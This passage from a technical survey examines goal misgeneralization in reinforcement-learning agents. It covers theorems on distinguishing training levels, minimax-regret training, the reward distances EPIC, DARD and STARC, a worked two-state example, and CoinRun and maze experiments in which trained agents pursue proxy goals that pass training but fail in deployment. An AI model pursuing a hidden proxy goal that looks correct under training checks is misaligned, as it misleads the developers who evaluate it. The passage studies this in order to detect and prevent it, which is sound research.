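For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 equally likely training levels are distinguishing, so α is 0.01. If ε is 0.02, C is 0.5 and β is 0.9, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

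The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training is likely to produce it. A value of α just above ε does not rule it out either. A policy that loses slightly more than 0.5 on each distinguishing level has a training loss of slightly more than 0.5 · α, so it still passes when α is 0.03. The training score excludes every policy that loses more than C on all the distinguishing levels only when α is at least 0.04. Even then, a policy that pursues the proxy in only some of those levels can pass.

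### Training against the worst levels

Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax expected regret replaces the fixed mix with an adversary, a second program that picks the mix on which the agent's regret is highest:

minimise over policies π: max over level distributions Λ of regret(π, Λ)

By Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable has regret of at most ε in deployment, for any mix of the available levels.

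1. An agent that can see the whole level can act optimally in each one. Some policy therefore has zero regret everywhere, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.
2. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on the worst mix.
3. The deployment mix is one of those the adversary could have picked, so regret there is no higher.

In the numerical example, the adversary can put all its weight on a level where the proxy policy loses more than 0.5, so that policy fails the 0.02 standard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of optimal on every possible mix of levels must meet the minimax standard. The guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect. For example, if the adversary can miss the worst regret by 0.1, the limit on deployment regret rises from 0.02 to 0.12.

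The adversary seeks high regret rather than low return. This matters because an adversary that sought low return could keep choosing a maze with the cheese walled off, where every policy gets a return of 0 and the agent learns nothing. Regret in that maze is also 0, so an adversary that seeks high regret has no reason to choose it.

Step 1 fails if the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse has time to open only one. Whatever the mouse does, its regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. The adversary can keep choosing these two-door levels, and the mouse then gains nothing by bringing its regret below 0.5 in other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound for this case, which in this example would allow a regret of 0.52 in deployment levels where the cheese is visible. They suggest a refined rule that ranks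 policies on the remaining levels once the worst case cannot improve.

### Distances between reward functions

A reward distance expresses the disagreement between two goals as one number. Subtracting one reward from the other does not work, because the result depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a huge difference without changing any choice. A very small reward and its negative are almost equal, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. The three main distances therefore start by removing differences that do not affect behaviour.

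Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping has lowered the reward for leaving s, it has lowered the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The other terms cancel the shaping at s′ and any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, the coverage distribution, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward makes no difference.

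The transition law appears nowhere in this calculation, and the regret bound that Gleave and colleagues prove holds under any transition law. An agent that optimises reward B instead of reward A loses at most

16 · K · ‖A‖ · EPIC(A, B) / (1 − γ)

under A. Here ‖A‖ is the size of the reward, and K is the most times more common any transition can be under the two optimal policies than in the coverage distribution. For 20 states and 5 actions, uniform coverage guarantees only that K is at most 2,000. With γ = 0.9 and ‖A‖ = 0.5, an EPIC distance of 0.001 then allows a regret of 160, although no return can exceed 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Perfect coverage, with K = 1, brings this down to 0.08.

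Because EPIC does not depend on the transition law, it has to evaluate rewards on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, and a reward learned from data can take any value there. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed DARD in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, which draws the next states from a model of the environment. They prove that DARD still removes shaping but give no regret bound, and they assume that the dynamics stay similar at deployment.

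STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), from Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, is a family of distances that also removes a third kind of difference. If "forward" works half the time, a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure is worth the same as a reward of 1 for every attempt. Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, without changing the average, affects no policy's expected return. One way to remove this along with shaping is

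c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

where S′ follows the environment's transition law and V is the value, under R, of some fixed policy. Dividing the result by its size removes scale, and the distance d is what then separates the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove bounds in both directions:

L · d ≤ (worst regret) / (best return − worst return) ≤ U · d

"Worst regret" here means the largest possible loss under one reward from switching to a policy that the other reward ranks at least as high as the old one. The constants L and U depend on the environment but not on the rewards. So d is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

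| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes potential shaping | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removes scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removes shifts between outcomes of an action | No | No | Yes |
| Depends on the transition law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proved bounds on regret | Upper | None | Upper and lower |

Gleave and colleagues argue that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, regret is 0 however different the goals are. This does not contradict the STARC result, because a STARC distance is specific to one environment. Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's upper bound grows with the size of the reward instead of the range of attainable returns. If every policy earns between 99 and 100, a loss of 1 is the largest possible, even though it is small relative to the returns.

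### Recomputing the distance under deployment dynamics

Skalse and colleagues recommend using a new environment's transition law in the formula when evaluating a reward there. In the earlier example of the robot in the corridor, the shaped reward is 1.1 instead of 0.1 for each step in the kitchen and −8.1 for each attempt to go forward. If the fixed policy is "always wait", the corridor has value 0 under both rewards, while the kitchen has value 1 under the true reward and 11 under the shaped one. Every entry of c(R) is then 0 except the one for "forward", which is the reward for trying plus 0.9 × (chance of success) × (value of the kitchen).

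| Floor | Chance that "forward" works | Entry under the true reward | Entry under the shaped reward | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Damp | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Wet | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.18 | Maximum |

The robot makes only one decision, so dividing by size leaves only the sign, and the distance jumps from 0 to its maximum when the chance of success falls below about 0.82. An environment with more decisions would give values in between. Total variation rises evenly over the same three floors, from 0 to 0.05 to 0.1, and doesn't show where the robot's behaviour changes.

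The shaped reward stops the robot on the wet floor because it differs from the potential shaping that Gleave and colleagues treat as harmless under every transition law. Their version subtracts 9 when the robot reaches the kitchen and nothing when an attempt fails, so the shaping cancels on any floor. The robot's reward subtracts 8.1 for every attempt, which matches their version on average only when 90% of attempts succeed. EPIC does not remove this difference, so with adequate coverage it gives a positive distance even on the dry floor. EPIC is therefore useful as a warning when the deployment dynamics are unknown, but STARC is the better choice if they are known.

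Someone without the explicit transition law can estimate the STARC formula from samples, but only after estimating a value function. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that this can take about as much computation as training a policy, which reward distances were supposed to avoid. They add that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the data contain few of the conceivable transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 of these, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. Their own distance adds averaging terms to handle such data.

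### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. In a continuous robot-arm task, their sampled estimate of the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, when the true distance is 0. The estimate still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order, so it could be used to rank rewards but not as a bound.

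Gleave and colleagues tested a change of environment by moving the wall in a maze. Two learned rewards at EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one produced near-expert policies in both the old maze and the new one. Two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, produced poor policies in both. They also designed a reward called Mirage to defeat the method. It matches the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. When computed over an expert's routes, its distance from the true reward was only 0.00005, yet policies trained on it were about as bad as the worst of the other policies. Computing the distance over a mix of expert and random routes raised it to 0.40. A proxy goal that persists through training is likely to resemble Mirage, since it too differs from the intended goal mainly in places that competent behaviour rarely reaches.

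EPIC can also rank learned rewards in the wrong order. In Wulfe and colleagues' robot-arm task, it placed a reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward than one learned by regression (distances of 0.165 and 0.182), but the policy trained on the preference-based reward scored 33 and the one trained on the regression-based reward scored 82. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly.

The newest evidence is less encouraging. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured the EPIC distance between rewards that language models had written for simulated robots and the benchmarks' own reference rewards. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other. Rewards from all the methods were much closer to the reference than random rewards were, so EPIC could distinguish them from random rewards but not predict which of them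 would score higher. One possible reason is that EPIC removes shaping by design, even though shaping can make a reward easier to learn from.

### Where the rival goal comes from

Every measure in this section requires both the intended goal and the goal the agent learned, and a developer rarely knows the second. Guessing it wrong gives the developer false confidence. If the mouse has learned to run to dead ends, the share of levels that distinguish "go to the corner" from "go to the cheese" may be a poor estimate of the share that distinguish its actual goal from "go to the cheese".

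In Brown and Young's mazes, agents generalised more by an object's shape than by its colour, and goals from an earlier stage of training persisted after the agents had learned a new one. Plausible candidates for the learned goal are therefore the most conspicuous features of the training goal and whatever the agent pursued before. When rewards are inferred, Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models by different methods and measuring the distances between them. Agreement among many models is some evidence that they are right, though they can share an error.

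Abdel Sadek and colleagues go further and argue that nobody needs to name the proxy, because the definition of minimax regret involves only the intended goal. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of its way, so the adversary picks those levels whether the mouse is heading for corners or dead ends. In their experiments, training against this adversary usually worked with much rarer distinguishing levels than ordinary training needed.

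The adversary has to estimate regret, however, because the best possible return in a level is usually unknown. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a common substitute, the highest return the agent has achieved in that level so far. But if the mouse has never reached the cheese in some level, its highest return there is 0, its estimated regret is also 0, and the adversary discards the level that would be most useful against goal misgeneralization. Another option is to train a second agent to supply the benchmark. According to *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this gives a bad estimate when the second agent gets no learning signal, and training one to optimality for each level takes a lot of computation.

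The reward must also be correct in the levels the adversary finds, which tend to be odd cases that the reward's designers did not have in mind. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows how a reward can fail even on an ordinary task. Under the benchmark's reward for walking and crawling, scripted humanoids that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well as the best trained ones. An adversary that uses a flawed reward would train the agent more on the cases where the reward is wrong.

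Finally, the developer must be able to include distinguishing levels in training. A simulator or level-editing program may be able to produce them. If it cannot, pursuing either goal earns the maximum score in every level the adversary can choose, and Theorem 2 does not cover the deployment levels where the goals differ.

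## A calculation: one small environment measured in several ways

The measures defined so far can rank two shifts differently by size. A case with two states and two actions, adapted from an example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, is small enough to work through by hand.

The agent is always in state 0 or state 1. It starts in each with probability 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The intended reward is 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The inferred reward is the negative of this, −1 for each step in state 1.

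In training, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, so its actions don't reveal which state it prefers. The intended reward is pure potential shaping here. With a potential of 2.25 for state 0 and 3.25 for state 1, the discounted average potential of the next state is 0.9 · (0.75 · 2.25 + 0.25 · 3.25) = 2.25. Subtracting this from each state's potential gives shaping terms of 2.25 − 2.25 = 0 and 3.25 − 2.25 = 1, which equal the intended reward. Subtracting these terms twice from the intended reward gives the inferred reward, so demonstrations can't distinguish the two rewards.

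Now consider two possible changes at deployment:

- **Shift A:** the probability of moving to state 0 falls from 0.75 to 0.25 for every state and action. The current has reversed, and the rudder is still disconnected.
- **Shift B:** the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.45, but only for action 0 in state 0. The rudder now works a little, and only at the west bank.

### Working out each number

**Total variation.** Under A, every transition changes by ½ · (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Under B, one transition changes by ½ · (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3 and the rest stay the same. The largest distance is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B.

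**Bisimulation.** This calculation follows the definition of Tao and colleagues and uses the intended reward in both environments. Under A, the cost W of transporting the old next-state distribution to the new one is the same for every state and action. The distance between a state and its counterpart is then 0.9W, and the distance between two mismatched states is 1 + 0.9W, because their rewards differ by 1. The cheapest plan leaves half the probability where it is and carries the other half across:

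W = 0.5 · 0.9W + 0.5 · (1 + 0.9W) = 0.9W + 0.5

So W is 5 and the same-state distance is 4.5.

Under B, the two states are at different distances from their counterparts. Let x be the distance for state 0 and y the distance for state 1.

1. Nothing has changed for an agent in state 1, so y = 0.9 · (0.75x + 0.25y).
2. For action 0 in state 0, a share of 0.3 has to go from the old state 0 to the new state 1. Those two states are 1 + y apart, so x = 0.9 · [0.45x + 0.25y + 0.3 · (1 + y)].
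3. Solving both equations gives x = 1.65 and y = 1.44.

These figures depend on how the reward difference is scaled. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) multiplies it by 1 − γ, which would turn 4.5 and 1.65 into 0.45 and 0.165. The ranking stays the same, but a threshold taken from one paper may be wrong by a factor of ten under another paper's definition.

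**State visits.** Suppose the agent picks its actions at random. In training, its discounted share of time in state 0 is 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.75 = 0.725. Under A it is 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.25 = 0.275, a difference of 0.45. Under B, a random action in state 0 leads back there with probability 0.6, so the share ν satisfies

ν = 0.05 + 0.9 · [0.6ν + 0.75 · (1 − ν)]

This gives ν = 0.639, a difference of 0.09. A classifier guessing from a single state whether it came from training or deployment would be much more accurate for A than for B. The estimated H-divergence would be 0.90 for A and 0.17 for B.

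With two states, each shaping subspace is a plane spanned by the constants and one other direction, so the second principal angle is the angle between those other directions. We find each direction by giving state 0 a potential of 0 and state 1 a potential of 1, computing the shaping term for each state-action pair, and subtracting the average.

| | State 0, action 0 | State 0, action 1 | State 1, action 0 | State 1, action 1 |
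|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shift A | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shift B | −0.7025 | −0.4325 | 0.5675 | 0.5675 |

The rows for training and A are identical, so the angle between them is 0°. The dot product of B's row and the training row is 1.135. Their lengths are 1.151 and 1, so the cosine is 1.135 / 1.151 = 0.986 and the angle is 9.5°.

**Regret.** The return here has no added term for randomness. Under A, the agent's actions make no difference, so regret is 0. Under B, the best policy for the intended reward takes action 0 in state 0, which leads to state 1 with probability 0.55 instead of 0.25. The share of time it spends in state 0 satisfies ν = 0.05 + 0.9 · [0.45ν + 0.75 · (1 − ν)], so ν = 0.571. It spends the remaining 0.429 in state 1, for a return of 4.29. A policy optimised for the inferred reward takes action 1 in state 0, spends 0.275 of its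 time in state 1 and gets 2.75, so its regret is 1.54. No policy can have a larger regret under B, because the best policy for the negative of a reward is the worst policy for the reward.

| | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total variation | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Largest same-state bisimulation distance | 4.5 | 1.65 |
| Difference in state visits | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Second principal angle | 0° | 9.5° |
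| Regret from using the inferred reward | 0 | 1.54 |

Of the four measures, only the angle ranks the harmful shift above the harmless one. But the example is built to produce this result. In A, no action matters, so no goal can affect what happens, and few people would deploy an agent there. The example shows that the measures can rank shifts in opposite orders, but not how often they do.

The bisimulation distances are also correct. Under A, the best attainable return rises by 4.5 from either state. Under B, it rises by 1.65 from state 0 and 1.44 from state 1. These increases equal the distances exactly, so the theorem that bisimulation distance bounds differences in optimal value is as tight as possible in this example. But every agent receives the gain under A, including one that is trying to avoid state 1.

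The angle also has to be computed directly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an upper bound on its sine that uses only the size of the change in transition probabilities. The bound is 12.7 for A and 3.8 for B, which is uninformative because a sine is never greater than 1. It also ranks the two shifts in the wrong order.

STARC and EPIC instead measure the distance between the two rewards. STARC, recomputed under the new transition law, is 0 for A and at its maximum for B, which matches the regret. EPIC does not use the transition law and is at its maximum for both. Both require the intended reward, which the developer is trying to infer.

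### What the angle leaves out

The angle depends only on the two transition laws, so it is 9.5° for B whatever reward the developer has inferred. The training demonstrations here are compatible with any multiple of the intended reward, whether positive, negative or zero. If the inferred reward is a positive multiple of the intended one, regret under B is 0. If it is a negative multiple, regret is 1.54. If it is zero everywhere, the agent is indifferent and its regret could be anywhere from 0 to 1.54. The angle describes how badly the worst of these candidates could do, whichever one the developer inferred.

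The angle can also misrank shifts when the inferred reward is wrong. In shift C, the rudder works only at the east bank. Action 0 in state 1 leads to state 0 with probability 0.45, and everything else stays at 0.75. Total variation is 0.3, the same as for B. The angle is larger than for B, at 12.4°, but the regret is smaller, at 1.02, because the boat is at the east bank less often and control there is worth less. The angle doesn't depend on how often the agent visits each state. Bisimulation distance (1.20 for C) and the difference in state visits (0.04) both correctly rank C below B, although they failed on A.

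The curvature measure of Villin and colleagues is meant to address this weakness, since it weighs each direction by how strongly the optimal policy responds to it. Their analysis uses episodes of fixed length and an expert that is partly random. Adapting it to discounting, with a weight of 1 on randomness, gives the following values along the direction that training leaves open:

| | Shift A | Shift B | Shift C |
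|---|---|---|---|
| Second principal angle | 0° | 9.5° | 12.4° |
| Curvature at the intended reward | 0 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Half the curvature times the squared error | 0 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Regret, with the randomness term | 0 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Regret, without it | 0 | 1.54 | 1.02 |

The curvature ranks all three shifts correctly, though by small margins, and the third row is close to the actual regret in the fourth. "Error" means the difference between the two rewards, which has length 2 after subtracting a constant. If the inferred reward were right, the error and the predicted regret would both be 0.

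The developer knows neither the intended reward nor the error, but can compute the curvature at the inferred reward. This gives 0.093 for B and 0.070 for C, so in this example the ranking is the same even though the inferred reward has the wrong sign. The developer has no similar substitute for the size of the error, and so can tell which shift is more sensitive to a mistake but not whether there is one.

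### How a pair can pass the rank test and still mislead

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's original example has two experts, both with the intended reward. The first acts in the training environment above. The second acts in an environment where the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises that probability to 0.25 + β.

At β = 0, the second environment is the one that shift A produces. The two shaping subspaces coincide, and the pair fails the test. For any β above 0, even one in a million, the pair passes. With two states, the test requires a rank of 2 · 2 − 1 = 3, and the proof uses a 3-by-3 block whose determinant is βγ(1 − γ), or 0.09β, which is above 0 whenever β is.

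But at β = 0.01, and with a weight of 1 on randomness, the first expert has zero regret under the opposite reward, and the second has a regret of about 0.0001. An algorithm that accepts any reward under which both experts are nearly optimal could therefore return the opposite reward.

The mistake greatly lowers the return in a third environment, where state 1 is permanent and the agent can leave state 0 only by taking action 1. A policy with the intended reward leaves at once, while one with the opposite reward stays in state 0 for as long as it can. If both planned without randomness, their returns would be 9.5 and 5, so the regret would be 4.5. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour include the randomness term and report a regret of about 4.81.

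(Their formula for the third environment, in both the main text and the appendix, puts the choice in state 1 instead of state 0. This looks like a misprint. As printed, the formula gives a regret of 1.14 and a distance of 0.80 between the two rewards once shaping is removed. The paper reports 4.81 and 1.51, and both figures match the version with the choice in state 0.)

The angle between the two experts' environments would have given some warning, because it is only 0.37° at β = 0.01 and 3.8° at β = 0.1, while the total variation is 0.5 in both cases. A smaller angle means that more data is needed to infer the reward. At β = 0.01, the second expert takes action 0 in state 0 49.8% of the time, and an expert with the opposite reward would take it 50.2% of the time. Telling these two experts apart with a 5% chance of error takes about 130,000 observed choices in that state. At β = 0.1, the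 figures are 47.6% and 52.4%, and about 1,200 choices are enough. An angle ten times as large therefore cuts the data required to about a hundredth, in line with the squared sine in the transfer theorem.

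## Controlled experiments with agents that learned a proxy goal

We knew both rewards in the boat example, but we don't with a trained neural network, so experimenters design the ambiguity into training. They train an agent in an environment where two goals lead to the same behaviour, change the environment by a controlled amount so that the goals lead to different behaviour, and record which one the agent pursues. The agents aren't retrained in the new environment, so the results don't test the theorems on reward transfer.

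### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2022, with games adapted from Procgen, a suite that generates a new layout for every level. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put it in a random place, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Varying the layouts had not prevented this because the coin's position stayed the same.

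They then trained more agents with the coin at a random position in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often agents skipped the coin, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. They separately counted capability failures, where the agent died or got stuck.

An agent that ignores the coin still touches it by accident now and then, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would run into an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never seen a misplaced coin skipped it less often than this baseline, so the coin attracted them somewhat. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so any attraction was probably weak.

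Shah and colleagues varied the coin's range of positions instead of the share of unusual levels. They placed the coin uniformly at random within the rightmost part of the level, changed that part's width, and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. The goal held even though the density ratio was infinite, since no training level had a coin in the left-hand 80%.

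In the maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right of a maze and varied the size of the region where the cheese could be, from 1 to 16. Mice trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers call this somewhat surprising, since the corner was already an imperfect guide to the cheese in training. With a 5-by-5 region, for example, a mouse that ran to the corner square and stopped would miss the cheese in most training mazes. The mouse plausibly learned something closer to "go to the upper right, then look for cheese", which works in all of them. Someone who counted the training mazes where the cheese was not in the corner square would have wrongly concluded that training had ruled out a proxy based on location.

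In a third game, Keys and Chests, the agent needs a key to open each chest and earns reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The proxy, collecting keys, was a step towards the intended goal of opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such proxies partly because the proxies occur more often than the reward itself.

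Shah and colleagues also created a gap between training and testing by changing only how long the agent ran. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for each collision with a monster. It can pick up shields, and when a monster collides with a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps and tested them all on 200. Monsters are almost always around during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on those has little reason to learn that shields are worthless once the monsters are gone. It collected more shields and fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps, but fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

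The result depended on whether training included situations without monsters, and 100-step episodes were long enough to include them. A measure based on episode length would still put the 100-step agent far from the test conditions, because its training episodes were half as long as the test episodes.

### The same share, different results

The CoinRun experiment did not test shares between 0% and 2% of distinguishing levels, which are levels where pursuing the proxy can reduce return under the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues covered this range in 2025 with three small grid games. They varied the share, α, from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested each agent on 256 levels from the generator of distinguishing levels.

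In *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In *Cheese on a Dish*, it usually shares a square with a dish, which can be anywhere. This version of *Keys and Chests* has 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in most distinguishing levels. The table lists the results of ordinary training alongside the earlier CoinRun result.

| Task | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which the intended goal held |
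|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Run to the end | Much better at 2%, with no smaller share tested except 0% |

Below these thresholds, agents still scored well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they scored well when measured by the proxy goal. They therefore failed because they pursued the wrong goal, not because they lacked capability.

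Only the mix of levels changed, so the principal angles and the total variation between transition laws are all zero in these runs, including those where the agent ignored the cheese completely.

Measures of how often each kind of level occurs do somewhat better. If the two level generators never produce the same level, the total variation between the training and test levels is 1 − α, and the density ratio is 1/α.

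| α | Total variation | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.99999 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 10 |

Both measures fall as α rises, so they rank the training sets correctly within each task. But total variation barely changes over the range where the behaviour changes, and neither measure has a threshold that works for all three tasks. At α = 1%, total variation is 0.99 and the density ratio is 100 in all three, yet the mouse pursued the cheese in the dish game and the proxy in the other two. A developer who found 1% sufficient in the dish game would have been wrong to rely on it in the corner game, although the two games differ only in what usually accompanies the cheese.

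This is compatible with the theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues that a misgeneralizing policy can pass training if α is no larger than the shortfall from optimal return that training allows. The shortfall depends on the task and on how long and how well the agent trains. In the dish game, much longer training made agents slightly more robust, as expected if the shortfall shrank. But the theorem doesn't determine which policy training will produce. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. That would fit the results here, since a fixed corner should be easier to find than a dish that moves, although the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

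### Changing the training method and not the environment

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in these games against a regret-seeking adversary. They compared two ways of choosing the levels:

- Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. It refills the store from the same generator that ordinary training uses.
- ACCEL does this too, but also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

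With each method, they either estimated regret from the agent's best past return on a level or computed it exactly with a graph algorithm. Exact computation is possible in a small grid but rarely in practice.

In the corner game, every combination kept the agent on the intended goal when the share of distinguishing levels (α) was 1%, while ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret did so in all three games at every positive α tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. When α was zero, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create distinguishing levels.

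The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high return there by luck, which makes the estimate of its regret too low.

At α = 1%, the goal a mouse learns in the corner game depends on the training algorithm, even though the level generator and the test levels are the same. The adversary arguably changes the training environment, because it picks distinguishing levels more often than the generator produces them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this increase, except in Keys and Chests with estimated regret. To account for it, a developer has to compute α from the levels the agent actually trained on, which aren't known until training is under way.

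Averages over test levels also hide a lot of variation. For the corner game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took a single maze, kept its walls and the mouse's starting point, and moved the cheese through 122 positions. They coloured each square by the return the mouse earned with the cheese there. With better training methods or a higher α, the mouse succeeded for a larger part of the map. So an agent can pursue the intended goal in one part of a maze and not in another, and a single distance for the whole environment can't show where the boundary lies. (Each map shows one trained agent, so its exact shape may owe something to chance.)

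### Predicting the choice maze by maze

In a 2023 post, Peli and Alex tried to predict such choices from the layout of each maze. They used a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in the top right 5-by-5 region. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that contained a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner split.

The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A useful predictor has to be more accurate.

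Peli and Alex tested 11 variables with logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. They fitted the weights on 80% of the runs, scored the predictions on the other 20%, and averaged over 1,000 random splits. They defined most variables in several ways, measuring distance in a straight line or in steps along the corridors, and taking "top right" to mean either the corner square or the whole region.

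| Single variable | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cheese to top right region, straight line | 77.5% |
| Cheese to top right square, straight line | 77.3% |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% |
| Cheese to decision square, steps | 75.4% |
| Cheese to top right region, steps | 73.5% |
| Cheese to top right square, steps | 73.2% |
| *Always predict "cheese"* | *71.4%* |
| Size of the cheese's coordinates | 71.3% |
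| Decision square to top right, all four versions | 70.8% to 71.2% |

During training, the cheese had always been in the top right, so its distance from there is a simple measure of departure from training. This distance helped predict whether the mouse would go for the cheese, which was less likely the farther the cheese was from the top right. The decision square had also almost always been inside the top right region during training, so its distance from there is an equally natural measure. On its own, though, that distance predicted the mouse's choice no better than a guess that ignored the maze.

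Three variables together reached 82.4% accuracy, cutting the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. They were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square and both distances from the cheese to the decision square. The six variables that each beat the baseline on their own reached 84.1% together.

It is harder to tell which distances the mouse responds to. In most mazes, cheese that is close in a straight line is also close in steps. Over these runs, the two distances from the cheese to the decision square had a correlation of 0.886. When two variables are strongly correlated (a problem called collinearity), a regression can predict well without showing which one accounts for the outcome. Here, collinearity made the variance of each distance's weight about 4.6 times what it would be if the two distances were uncorrelated.

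One symptom is that a variable's weight can change sign when other variables are added. The number of steps from the cheese to the corner had a negative weight on its own, meaning that cheese farther from the corner was less attractive. With all six variables in the model, the weight became positive, which would mean the mouse preferred cheese farther from the corner. Peli and Alex treated such reversals as artifacts and trusted only the three variables whose signs stayed the same.

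Peli and Alex also removed variables to see how much accuracy fell. Leaving out either of the two correlated distances lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the other could substitute for it, while leaving out both lowered it by about five. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not lower accuracy. Peli and Alex are therefore only weakly confident that this distance matters in its own right.

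Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) report the same 82.4% in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, and conclude more firmly that the mouse responds to how near the cheese looks, even after accounting for the number of steps. They found mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen other networks trained with different cheese regions. That supports the general picture, but given the second batch, the claim about straight-line distance still seems its weakest part.

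The evidence for the number of steps is better because it includes an intervention. Peli and Alex redrew the walls of some mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing any straight-line distances. The mouse then became reliably less likely to set off towards the cheese.

However, the regression had two large advantages as a forecasting method. Peli and Alex chose which distances to measure after watching videos of this mouse, when they already knew that its proxy was the top right corner. They also fitted the weights to its observed behavior in thousands of mazes. A developer who didn't suspect a proxy would have no reason to measure the distance from the cheese to one particular corner, and before deployment would have no record of the agent's choices in mazes like these.

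### Agents that differ only in their random seed

Using any of these predictors means assuming that the same training produces the same goal. Langosco and colleagues got consistent results across several random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. But a study of another of their experiments found that the seed can greatly affect the result.

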